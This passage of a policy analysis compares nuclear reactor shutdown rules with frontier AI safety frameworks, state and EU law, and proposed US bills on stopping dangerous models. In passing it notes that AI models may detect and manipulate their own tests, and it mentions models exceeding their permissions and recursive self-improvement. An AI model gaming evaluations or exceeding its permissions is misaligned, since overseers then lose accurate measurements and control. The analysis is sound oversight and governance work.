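The difference matters for Astra, the model that OpenAI rated Critical three months later. The legal framework's highest cybersecurity tier has almost the same definition as Critical, but only the Preparedness Framework requires OpenAI to halt further development of a model at that level. In the legal framework, OpenAI promises not to deploy a model while the remaining risk is unacceptable, and says it may approve continued development if the risk is acceptable. So even if OpenAI broke its promise to halt work on Astra, it did not necessarily break California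 law.

The attorney general could argue that the Preparedness Framework also counts as a framework under SB 53. The law defines a framework by its function, as a company's documented protocols for managing catastrophic risk, and OpenAI writes that the two documents together describe its practices. OpenAI could respond that it has clearly identified the other document as its SB 53 framework.

The legal framework is also vague about doubtful cases. OpenAI writes that it has treated models as crossing a threshold when it could not rule this out, but it does not promise to do so every time.

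OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the document. Material changes go to a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board and to the board of OpenAI Ireland "for oversight", and OpenAI publishes its reasons within 30 days, the deadline in SB 53. The document does not say whether either body can refuse a change.

### Europe and New York

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but it helps companies show that they are complying with the AI Act, which is mandatory. Companies that sign the code's safety chapter write their own frameworks and can revise them if they record what they changed and why. They must also give updated versions to the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models.

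A European developer that weakens a threshold faces more legal risk than one in California, because the AI Act separately requires providers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce systemic risks, even if they rewrite their frameworks. The Act lets the Commission require a provider to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The Act set 2 August 2026 as the start date for these enforcement powers.

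The Commission is therefore an outside body with the power to stop a model, which California lacks. But a recall only removes the model from the European market, and does not stop the company from training it or using it in the United States.

Under its framework, OpenAI reviews its compliance with the Code at least once a year and promises a plan to correct any failure to comply. Every six months, it considers whether to update the safety report on its most capable models. It considers an update unnecessary if it plans to release a more capable model within a month, even though people may keep using the older model.

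SB 53 has also inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, according to Ziosi. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Under the terms announced at the signing, developers must publish their safety protocols and report incidents within 72 hours, compared with California's usual 15 days. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Like California, New York relies mainly on rules that the developers write.

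### Voluntary commitments in Washington

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily submit their most powerful models for government testing up to 30 days before release, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026).

In the autumn, the White House and some of the leading AI companies released a Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, Londono (2026) describes it as a voluntary document that charts a path towards self-regulation. He considers it a positive step in many ways but thinks it leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered. Because the commitment is voluntary, a company would not break the law by ignoring it.

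The government can still put pressure on companies. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that a White House body called the SI Force has told frontier developers to hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. They also write that a bill requiring government approval for each release would in effect formalise the administration's current approach. If so, companies already treat voluntary review as something close to a licence. But a later administration could drop an informal practice much more easily than a law.

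In a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September, before the companies signed, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in calling for binding government standards. They objected that voluntary transparency reaches "only as far as tech companies will allow", and that neither the public nor legislators could tell whether companies were following their own commitments.

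### Bills that would create a power to stop

Several bills would give a federal official that power, though none had become law by early December. On 23 July, Representative Ted Lieu proposed letting the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

The FRONTIER Act appeared on the same day. Its sponsors wanted independent audits, incident reports and uniform national standards to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Representative Lori Trahan later revised the bill so it would not override stronger state laws. Jay Obernolte, the Republican who sponsored the original, has not formally backed the new version.

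Hashim and colleagues compare the revised FRONTIER Act with Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and the SAFE AI Act, a draft from two House Democrats and a House Republican. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, and none would override stronger state laws. The table also includes the plan that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published on 30 November.

| Proposal | Who would test or judge a model | Who could stop it, and when |
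|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organisations, without binding federal safety standards | The government could block a dangerous model |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organisations, as part of a licensing system | A company could not release an advanced model without approval |
| SAFE AI Act | Government evaluators inside companies, using government standards | The Commerce Secretary could block a release; emergency powers would start almost immediately, most other measures after 18 months |
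| Amodei's plan | The government or licensed private testers, with capability thresholds in law | Testing could lead to a block on release or internal training; a waiting period would also apply automatically |

The bills differ in what happens when a model's safety is uncertain. Under MONITOR, the company has to wait for approval. Under FRONTIER, the government has to act to prevent a release, so delay or weak evidence favours the company. A similar burden of proof helped keep the Davis-Besse reactor running.

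They also differ on models that are never released. Requiring approval for release would not cover a model like Anthropic's Model 2, which the company planned to use only internally. The SAFE AI Act would have evaluators test models before internal use as well.

The SAFE AI Act is the only one of the three that directly addresses the speed of AI development. It would let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body that tests AI models, require companies to stay within "bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit development inputs such as computing power. The Center could also require a set level of human oversight, which Hashim and colleagues think would let it ban fully automated AI research.

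They consider it the strongest of the bills but object to the 18-month wait. Even if Congress passed the bill in January 2027, most of it would not apply until July 2028. The sponsors published an outline on 19 November and a full draft on 2 December, according to Targeted News Service.

The government would have emergency powers in the meantime. The press release *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes these as a way to stop models that pose "a serious and immediate danger". They would help if a model were already attacking computer systems, but much less if test results were ambiguous, as Anthropic found with biological weapons. For ambiguous cases, the bill depends on the standards and evaluators that would arrive later.

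### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei also proposes that after training a significantly more capable model, a company would have to wait before using it to improve the next one, even if nobody had found a problem. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario’s ‘Pacing 2.0’*, reports that Amodei proposes 60 to 90 days. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI with less and less human involvement.

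The wait would give people time to study a model before it helps to design its successor, but it would end after a fixed number of days, whatever they found. A reactor must shut down if the crew have not made the repair within the completion time, whereas a developer could continue once the wait was over. Another part of Amodei's plan would therefore have to stop a model that failed its tests during the wait. He proposes capability thresholds that would block training or deployment if safety and security had not kept up.

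A fixed wait slows development proportionally more as development gets faster. If each new model takes 120 days to produce, and nothing useful can happen during the wait, a 60-day wait makes each cycle 50 per cent longer. If AI cuts the normal cycle to 30 days, the same wait triples its length. The real effect would be smaller because researchers could keep working with the previous model.

Anthropic has adopted a shorter version for itself. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use the model for research on making future models more capable, but it can still do safety and security work with it. The company also postponed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic wanted time to secure the weights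 and improve its alignment work, and that no security incident caused the delay. According to Parekh, the company has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its classifiers against misuse improve.

These steps take Anthropic time, which makes them more convincing than a promise about a future model. But Parekh notes that Amodei calls them experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic began them voluntarily and can end them whenever it chooses.

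### Would the rules protect the public or the leading companies?

Amodei's plan has been called regulatory capture, meaning that an industry shapes the rules to suit itself. Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had used the term. Some people were suspicious of Anthropic's motives before the plan appeared. Scientific American noted that an earlier call for a pause came days after Anthropic had confidentially filed to go public. Sceptics thought such warnings could be a business strategy to attract attention to the frontier of AI while the company kept racing towards it.

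Anthropic's critics got better evidence in October, when Politico published a draft bill that the company had been showing to legislators. In *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, Hashim (2026) judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make it even harder to legally prevent a dangerous release. According to The Next Web, the government would have had to convince a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic said it would rewrite that part.

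Amodei took a different position six weeks later. He now wants federal law to be mainly a minimum standard that states could exceed in most areas. He also wants companies to remain liable for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care, even if they obey the new rules. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with him on both points but considers Anthropic's own safety standards woefully inadequate.

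The waiting period is also an odd way for a leading company to protect its position, because the rules would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and a developer that was catching up might not have to wait at all if its model merely matched an existing one. Regulatory capture is a more serious concern for the testing rules, because companies that helped choose the tests or the licensed testers could get official approval without much scrutiny.

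### How much speed to give up

Amodei accepts that slowing down has disadvantages, and calls six weeks very substantial when leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart. In his essay, he rejects a full stop partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He believes AI can be built safely, and writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think otherwise. Parekh reports that Amodei puts the US lead over China at rarely more than six to twelve months. A single wait of 60 to 90 days would use up part of that lead, and repeated waits could use up all of it unless China slowed down as well. This is one reason Amodei also wants tighter controls on exports to China.

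Häggström (2026) thinks Amodei is giving up far too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, he compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He thinks the only safe choice is to stop the car, while Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. Häggström supposes that self-improving AI might need six more generations of models to reach a dangerous level. Six waits of 14 days would add only 84 days. Six of the waits that Amodei proposes for the law would add 12 to 18 months, which is enough time to do serious safety research.

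Investors did not seem to think the voluntary steps would cost Anthropic much. Parekh notes that its shares rose about 8 per cent in early trading on the day of the announcement. Investors may have expected a short delay, or welcomed the prospect of rules that would also bind competitors.

### Measuring when a rule applies

A legally required waiting period also needs a clear test of when a model is significantly more capable than the last. If the law applied only to improvements of more than 20 per cent on some agreed scale, a company could train five models in a row, each 10 per cent better than the one before, and never have to wait. The fifth would be 61 per cent better than the model the company started with. Legislators could prevent this by comparing each new model with the last one that went through a waiting period.

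They would still have to agree on the scale. Capability tests are often ambiguous. The SAFE AI Act would also allow limits on computing power. These are easier to check, but a fixed limit would become less strict as training methods improved.

Unreliable tests are a good reason to let a regulator revise them and to place evaluators inside companies, where they can see more than a published score. They are a weaker reason to let developers decide whether to stop, since developers rely on the same uncertain tests and lose money if they stop.

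## Where the reactor comparison holds and where it fails

The table compares reactor technical specifications with Anthropic's current policy (version 3.4), OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and California's SB 53.

| Part of the rule | Reactor specifications | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's framework | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A reading or piece of equipment fails a listed condition | Four capability thresholds; a delay also depends on rivals' conduct | High or Critical capability in three areas | Whatever the developer's own framework sets |
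| Who measures it | A licensed senior operator, with NRC inspectors reviewing | Anthropic, with outside review in some cases | OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and leadership | The developer |
| Required action | Repair or take other listed steps, or else shut down | Keep stated protections and report risks; delay work in two scenarios | High: safeguards before release. Critical: halt development until OpenAI specifies safeguards | Follow the published framework |
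| Time allowed | Set for each fault, such as 72 hours for a diesel generator | None for a delay; 30 days to publish an analysis of a significantly riskier internal model | None | None for stopping; 15 days to report most serious incidents |
| Exceptions | Enforcement discretion; emergencies | No duty to delay if evidence about rivals is lacking | A rival's careless system, under four conditions | Whatever the framework allows |
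| Who can amend it | The NRC, usually at the company's request | Anthropic's board, after consulting its Trust | OpenAI's chief executive | The developer, which must publish its reasons |
| Who enforces it | The NRC | Anthropic, with a yearly outside check of procedures | OpenAI, with oversight by a board committee | The state attorney general |

California does not necessarily enforce the documents in the two middle columns. GovAI notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a separate framework to meet their legal duties.

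Critics of nuclear comparisons argue that AI is too different because it is software with many uses, private companies develop it, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 works that draw on nuclear history and replies that a comparison can be useful without close similarity. If a nuclear policy would fail for AI, we can still learn from finding out why. Much of that literature concerns weapons and treaties. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) argues that civilian nuclear power avoids many of the objections to the weapons comparison and is the most direct parallel among the industries the paper examines.

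### Judging a machine and judging a model

Many reactor triggers are instrument readings or plain facts about equipment, such as whether a generator starts. AI thresholds describe what a model could do, or what someone could do with its help. OpenAI chooses pass marks for its automated tests in advance, but its final decision reflects "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence". Anthropic says it cannot yet give much detail on which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold.

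Reactor operators also rely on judgement. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Be or Not to Be (Shutdown)* explains that the decision is easy when a component is clearly broken but can otherwise be "not so clear-cut". Under the NRC's *Operability Determinations* (2019), which guides the agency's inspectors, a senior operator needs "reasonable assurance" rather than certainty that equipment would work in an accident. The operator may rely on analysis, a partial test, past experience or engineering judgement.

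For example, a diesel generator's bearing might run hot during a test. The operator decides that the generator is still operable, but an inspector finds that the manufacturer's manual sets a temperature limit lower than the one that triggers the plant's alarm. They then have to discuss whether the generator would work in an accident. The NRC acknowledged in *Generic Letter 91-18* that its staff had applied the guidance on such questions inconsistently because the decisions are complex.

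In one way, the NRC treats doubtful cases more leniently than Anthropic and OpenAI recently have. Once an operator has declared equipment operable, the NRC presumes that it remains so until someone finds a problem that has more than a trivial effect on its function, and an inspector's concern is not enough to end that presumption. Anthropic applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4, and OpenAI to Astra, because they could not rule out a dangerous capability.

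The difference makes sense because the tests have to show opposite things. A reactor operator wants to show that a generator works, and a successful start is good evidence that it does. An AI developer usually wants to show that a model cannot do something. If the model fails a test, a more skilled user might still get it to succeed, so OpenAI treats any single round of testing as a lower bound on a model's ability. Anthropic also warns that AI may increasingly be able to detect and manipulate a test, which a diesel generator cannot do.

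AI triggers are therefore less reliable than most reactor triggers, but both fields have to manage the incentives of the person making the judgement. According to GovAI, Anthropic argued that its old policy discouraged it from declaring that a model had crossed a threshold, because the declaration could require expensive safeguards or a pause. A reactor operator has a similar reason to call a generator with a hot bearing operable. But the operator holds a personal licence, must test the generator monthly, and works at a plant with resident inspectors. Governments could introduce similar licences and inspectors for AI companies without waiting for better capability tests.

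### What stopping achieves

A reactor becomes safer after it shuts down, because the chain reaction stops and the decay heat falls, but an AI model remains just as capable when its developer stops work. The developer has to protect the weights for as long as they exist, and if someone has already copied them, the copies remain usable. Hatz notes that Sastry and colleagues, who compare controls on AI chips with controls on uranium, found no direct nuclear parallel to the spread of trained weights.

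Shutting down a reactor carries its own risk, as the industry argues when it asks for longer deadlines. On 12 February 1982, unit 1 of the McGuire plant in North Carolina lost its ability to inject emergency cooling water at high pressure. Its specifications required a fairly rapid shutdown. The NRC's *Issue 59* describes the resulting concern that a shutdown can make an accident more likely while the equipment for dealing with it is broken, and that the shutdown itself may even require that equipment.

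Analysts working for the NRC considered a boiling water reactor that had lost two backup cooling systems. They compared shutting it down immediately with running it for another day, and NRC staff then analyzed longer periods.

| Choice | Estimated core damage frequency, per million reactor-years |
|---|---|
| Shut down immediately | 3.5 |
| Keep running for 1 day | 2.2 |
| Keep running for 1.5 days | 3.2 |
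| Keep running for 2 days | 4.3 |

On these figures, continuing to run was safer for about the first day and a half, and after that shutting down was safer. The NRC thought all four figures were probably about 30 times too high, but dividing them all by the same number does not change which choice is safer.

The comparison depends heavily on the chance that shutting down would cut off the reactor's normal water supply. The analysts put this at 0.25 per cent, partly by assuming that half of a certain group of disturbances happen during shutdown and that half of those cause a complete loss of supply. If the true chance were half as large, keeping the reactor running would be the safer choice for less than a day. The NRC decided the uncertainty was too great to settle the matter. It concluded that the emergency exception had dealt with much of the safety problem, and left possible changes for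 a wider project to improve the specifications.

A stopping rule can therefore be worthwhile even when stopping is risky, but whoever writes it needs some idea of how the risks of stopping and continuing compare over time. That comparison is much harder for AI, because it has to account for how much safety work a pause allows, whether rivals would also slow down, and how much more dangerous their models would become if they did not.

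The effect of stopping also depends on when a company stops. If it stops before training a dangerous model, it at least avoids creating that model itself. If the model runs only on the company's servers, the company can withdraw it. But once the weights are public, nobody can reliably recall them. A shutdown rule borrowed from reactors is therefore much more useful for training, internal use and online services than for models that people can download.

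### One regulator and many competitors

The NRC licenses every US power reactor. If one plant shuts down for a week, its owner loses money but does not fall behind in a technological race, and the plants that replace its electricity do not become more dangerous as a result. An AI developer that stops could lose its lead to a company in another country with weaker rules.

But US law requires reactor owners to have a licence, so common rules do not depend on voluntary restraint, and a careful owner does not have to wait for a careless one to agree. A government could also require licences for the AI companies within its reach. It would not need a world regulator first, since nuclear safety regulation still differs between countries. The nuclear regulators of Canada, Britain and the United States write in a joint paper on AI in the nuclear industry that they share safety as their primary goal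 but may differ in their activities, frameworks and philosophies (CNSC, UK ONR and US NRC, 2024).

National law is only a partial answer, because a country may hesitate to restrict its own developers while foreign ones continue. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes starting with national rules and then having an international agency harmonise and monitor them. It acknowledges that the international regime for nuclear energy took decades to establish. Hatz, Boudreaux and colleagues argue that the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only when the superpowers saw a mutual interest in limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. They think a broad agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers similarly understand how they would benefit from restraint.

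A legally powerful regulator can also be pressured to relax its rules. Guerra and Khlaaf, writing for the AI Now Institute, argue that AI companies' claims that they urgently need energy have put unprecedented pressure on nuclear regulators. Governments are reconsidering established principles, such as keeping radiation exposure as low as reasonably achievable, without well-tested alternatives. The race to build AI could therefore weaken the reactor regulation that others are trying to use as a model for AI.

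### Limits without a long operating history

Reactor limits are based on accident analysis and operating experience. Engineers can calculate how much pressure a steel pipe will withstand, and they can test samples of the metal. AI developers have no comparable theory that predicts which dangerous abilities a model will gain from training.

AI safeguards are also harder to analyse. *Adapting cybersecurity frameworks to manage frontier AI risks* (2024) recommends borrowing the nuclear principle of several layers of defence, but warns that it is harder to estimate how likely AI safeguards are to fail. Duplication is also less useful in software. A second diesel generator can often run when the first breaks, but a second copy of the same classifier will usually miss the same dangerous request.

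Early reactor specifications were crude too. The eCFR's *§ 50.36 Technical specifications* treats the entire safety analysis report as the specifications for any early licence that did not designate its own. A whole report would be hard for operators to use when a pump has just failed. Deadlines also varied. For faults that the specifications did not cover, one older document in the NRC's files requires operators to proceed to hot shutdown immediately and reach cold shutdown within the next 36 hours. Another allows eight hours to reach hot shutdown and 30 more to reach cold shutdown.

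The NRC and the industry improved these rules considerably, but it took them almost 24 years to get from the 1968 regulation to the improved standard specifications of 1992. Many reactors ran throughout that period, so a lesson from one year still applied to the same machines a decade later. AI developers replace their leading models much faster. Anthropic published five versions of its policy between February and July 2026, which let it correct mistakes quickly but left it little time to learn how well each version worked.

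The history of reactor rules is therefore a good argument for writing imperfect limits now and improving them later, but a weaker one for starting with loose limits. The NRC had years of operating experience to justify lengthening its early repair deadlines, whereas an AI developer that loosens a threshold because the science is immature has no such evidence.

### Proposals to borrow from reactor regulation

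Several researchers want AI developers to carry the burden of proof. Hatz reports that Wasil, Clymer and colleagues recommend "affirmative safety", a principle of modern nuclear regulation. Developers would have to show that their work keeps certain risks below levels set in advance. Anthropic recommends strong arguments for safety, and thinks third parties should probably decide which developers have to make them and whether the arguments are good enough. The main obstacle is that regulators would have to choose an acceptable level of risk and a credible way to estimate it. Anthropic acknowledges that developers may have very different ideas of a good risk assessment.

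*Catastrophic Liability* also supports adapting safety cases from nuclear power, but warns against rules that reward superficial compliance with predetermined procedures. At Davis-Besse, for example, the owner could complete the required inspections without seeing every nozzle. But a safety case can also be superficial unless someone outside the company has the expertise and power to reject it.

Making companies pay for accidents could give them another reason to be careful. But the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 caps nuclear operators' liability for radiological damage at the maximum insurance available to the industry. A similar cap for AI would leave the public to pay part of the cost of a large catastrophe, so liability could not replace the power to stop a dangerous model.

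*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* recommends that developers define the maximum risk they will accept and include safety margins, because dangerous abilities may appear unexpectedly. It also recommends that they set thresholds for how well their safeguards must work, and pause development or deployment if they cannot meet them. Such a rule would be stricter than OpenAI's duty to halt, which ends once the company has specified safeguards, but it would require reliable measurements of both the model and the safeguards.

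OpenAI's threshold for AI self-improvement shows how hard it is to find a trigger that is both measurable and early. A model reaches the Critical level if it causes a generation's worth of improvement in one-fifth of the time this took in 2024 (for example, in four weeks) and the pace continues for several months. Outsiders with access to the data could check this fairly objectively. But at that pace, about three generations of improvement would occur in three months, before the trigger is met. OpenAI therefore has an alternative trigger, a "superhuman research-scientist agent", which should give an earlier warning but depends much more on judgement.

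Capability may also be too narrow a trigger. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites a proposal for a "safe operating limit" that would also take account of society, governance, ethics and the model's behaviour. Reactor specifications similarly limit many conditions at once. A regulator could measure some aspects of behaviour, such as how often a model exceeds its permissions, but it would be much harder to set a limit for society or ethics that two inspectors would apply the same way.

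Researchers have paid less attention to deadlines. The domestic safety proposals that Hatz describes cover risk thresholds, audits, liability and incident reports, but not a reactor-style completion time. The closest is Ortega's recommendation that developers decide in advance which events they must report. A more complete rule might give a developer 14 days to resolve an ambiguous test result, restrict the model in the meantime, and require a halt if the result were still unclear. Nobody has the data to show that 14 days is right, and some useful laboratory studies take much longer. But reactor specifications have also included deadlines with little recorded justification, such as the one hour allowed under LCO 3.0.3. Even an imperfect deadline would prevent a developer from investigating indefinitely while still using the model.

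Several of the works that Hatz reviews call for a single outside body, like the NRC, with clear authority over audits or incidents. Some would have private auditors check a company's management and security while public officials handle the tests most important to safety. Such a body would need deep technical expertise and access to commercially sensitive information. It would also have to regulate systems that are hard to explain, with safety goals that may be unclear.

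*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* describes stronger controls that begin before a model exists. Governments might require approval for each frontier training run, independent tests throughout training, and audits of data centres. Companies that broke the rules might lose the right to accumulate large numbers of advanced chips. Chips are easy to count, but a government that controls few of them would have little leverage over companies that can get them elsewhere.

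Companies could take smaller steps without a new law. GovAI suggests that Anthropic commit to minimum staffing or spending on its safety goals, and require board approval before deploying models above a set capability level. These steps would be relatively cheap and easy to check, although the board would still be part of the company. GovAI also argues that the lack of established outside reviewers doesn't fully excuse limited outside review, because Anthropic could help create demand for reviewers by promising to work with them.

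Voluntary measures may still fail where they are most burdensome. The *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) cites a study which found that AI companies had kept earlier voluntary commitments inconsistently. They did best on measures such as watermarking, which helps people identify AI-generated material, and worst on securing model weights.

A law could address this by requiring a regulator's approval before a developer loosens its own framework, as the NRC must approve changes to a reactor's specifications. The regulator could begin before reliable tests existed for every dangerous ability, because it could often tell from the wording alone that a new version permits something the old one prohibited. Developers might respond by writing vaguer or weaker frameworks from the start, so the regulator would also need the power to reject the first version.
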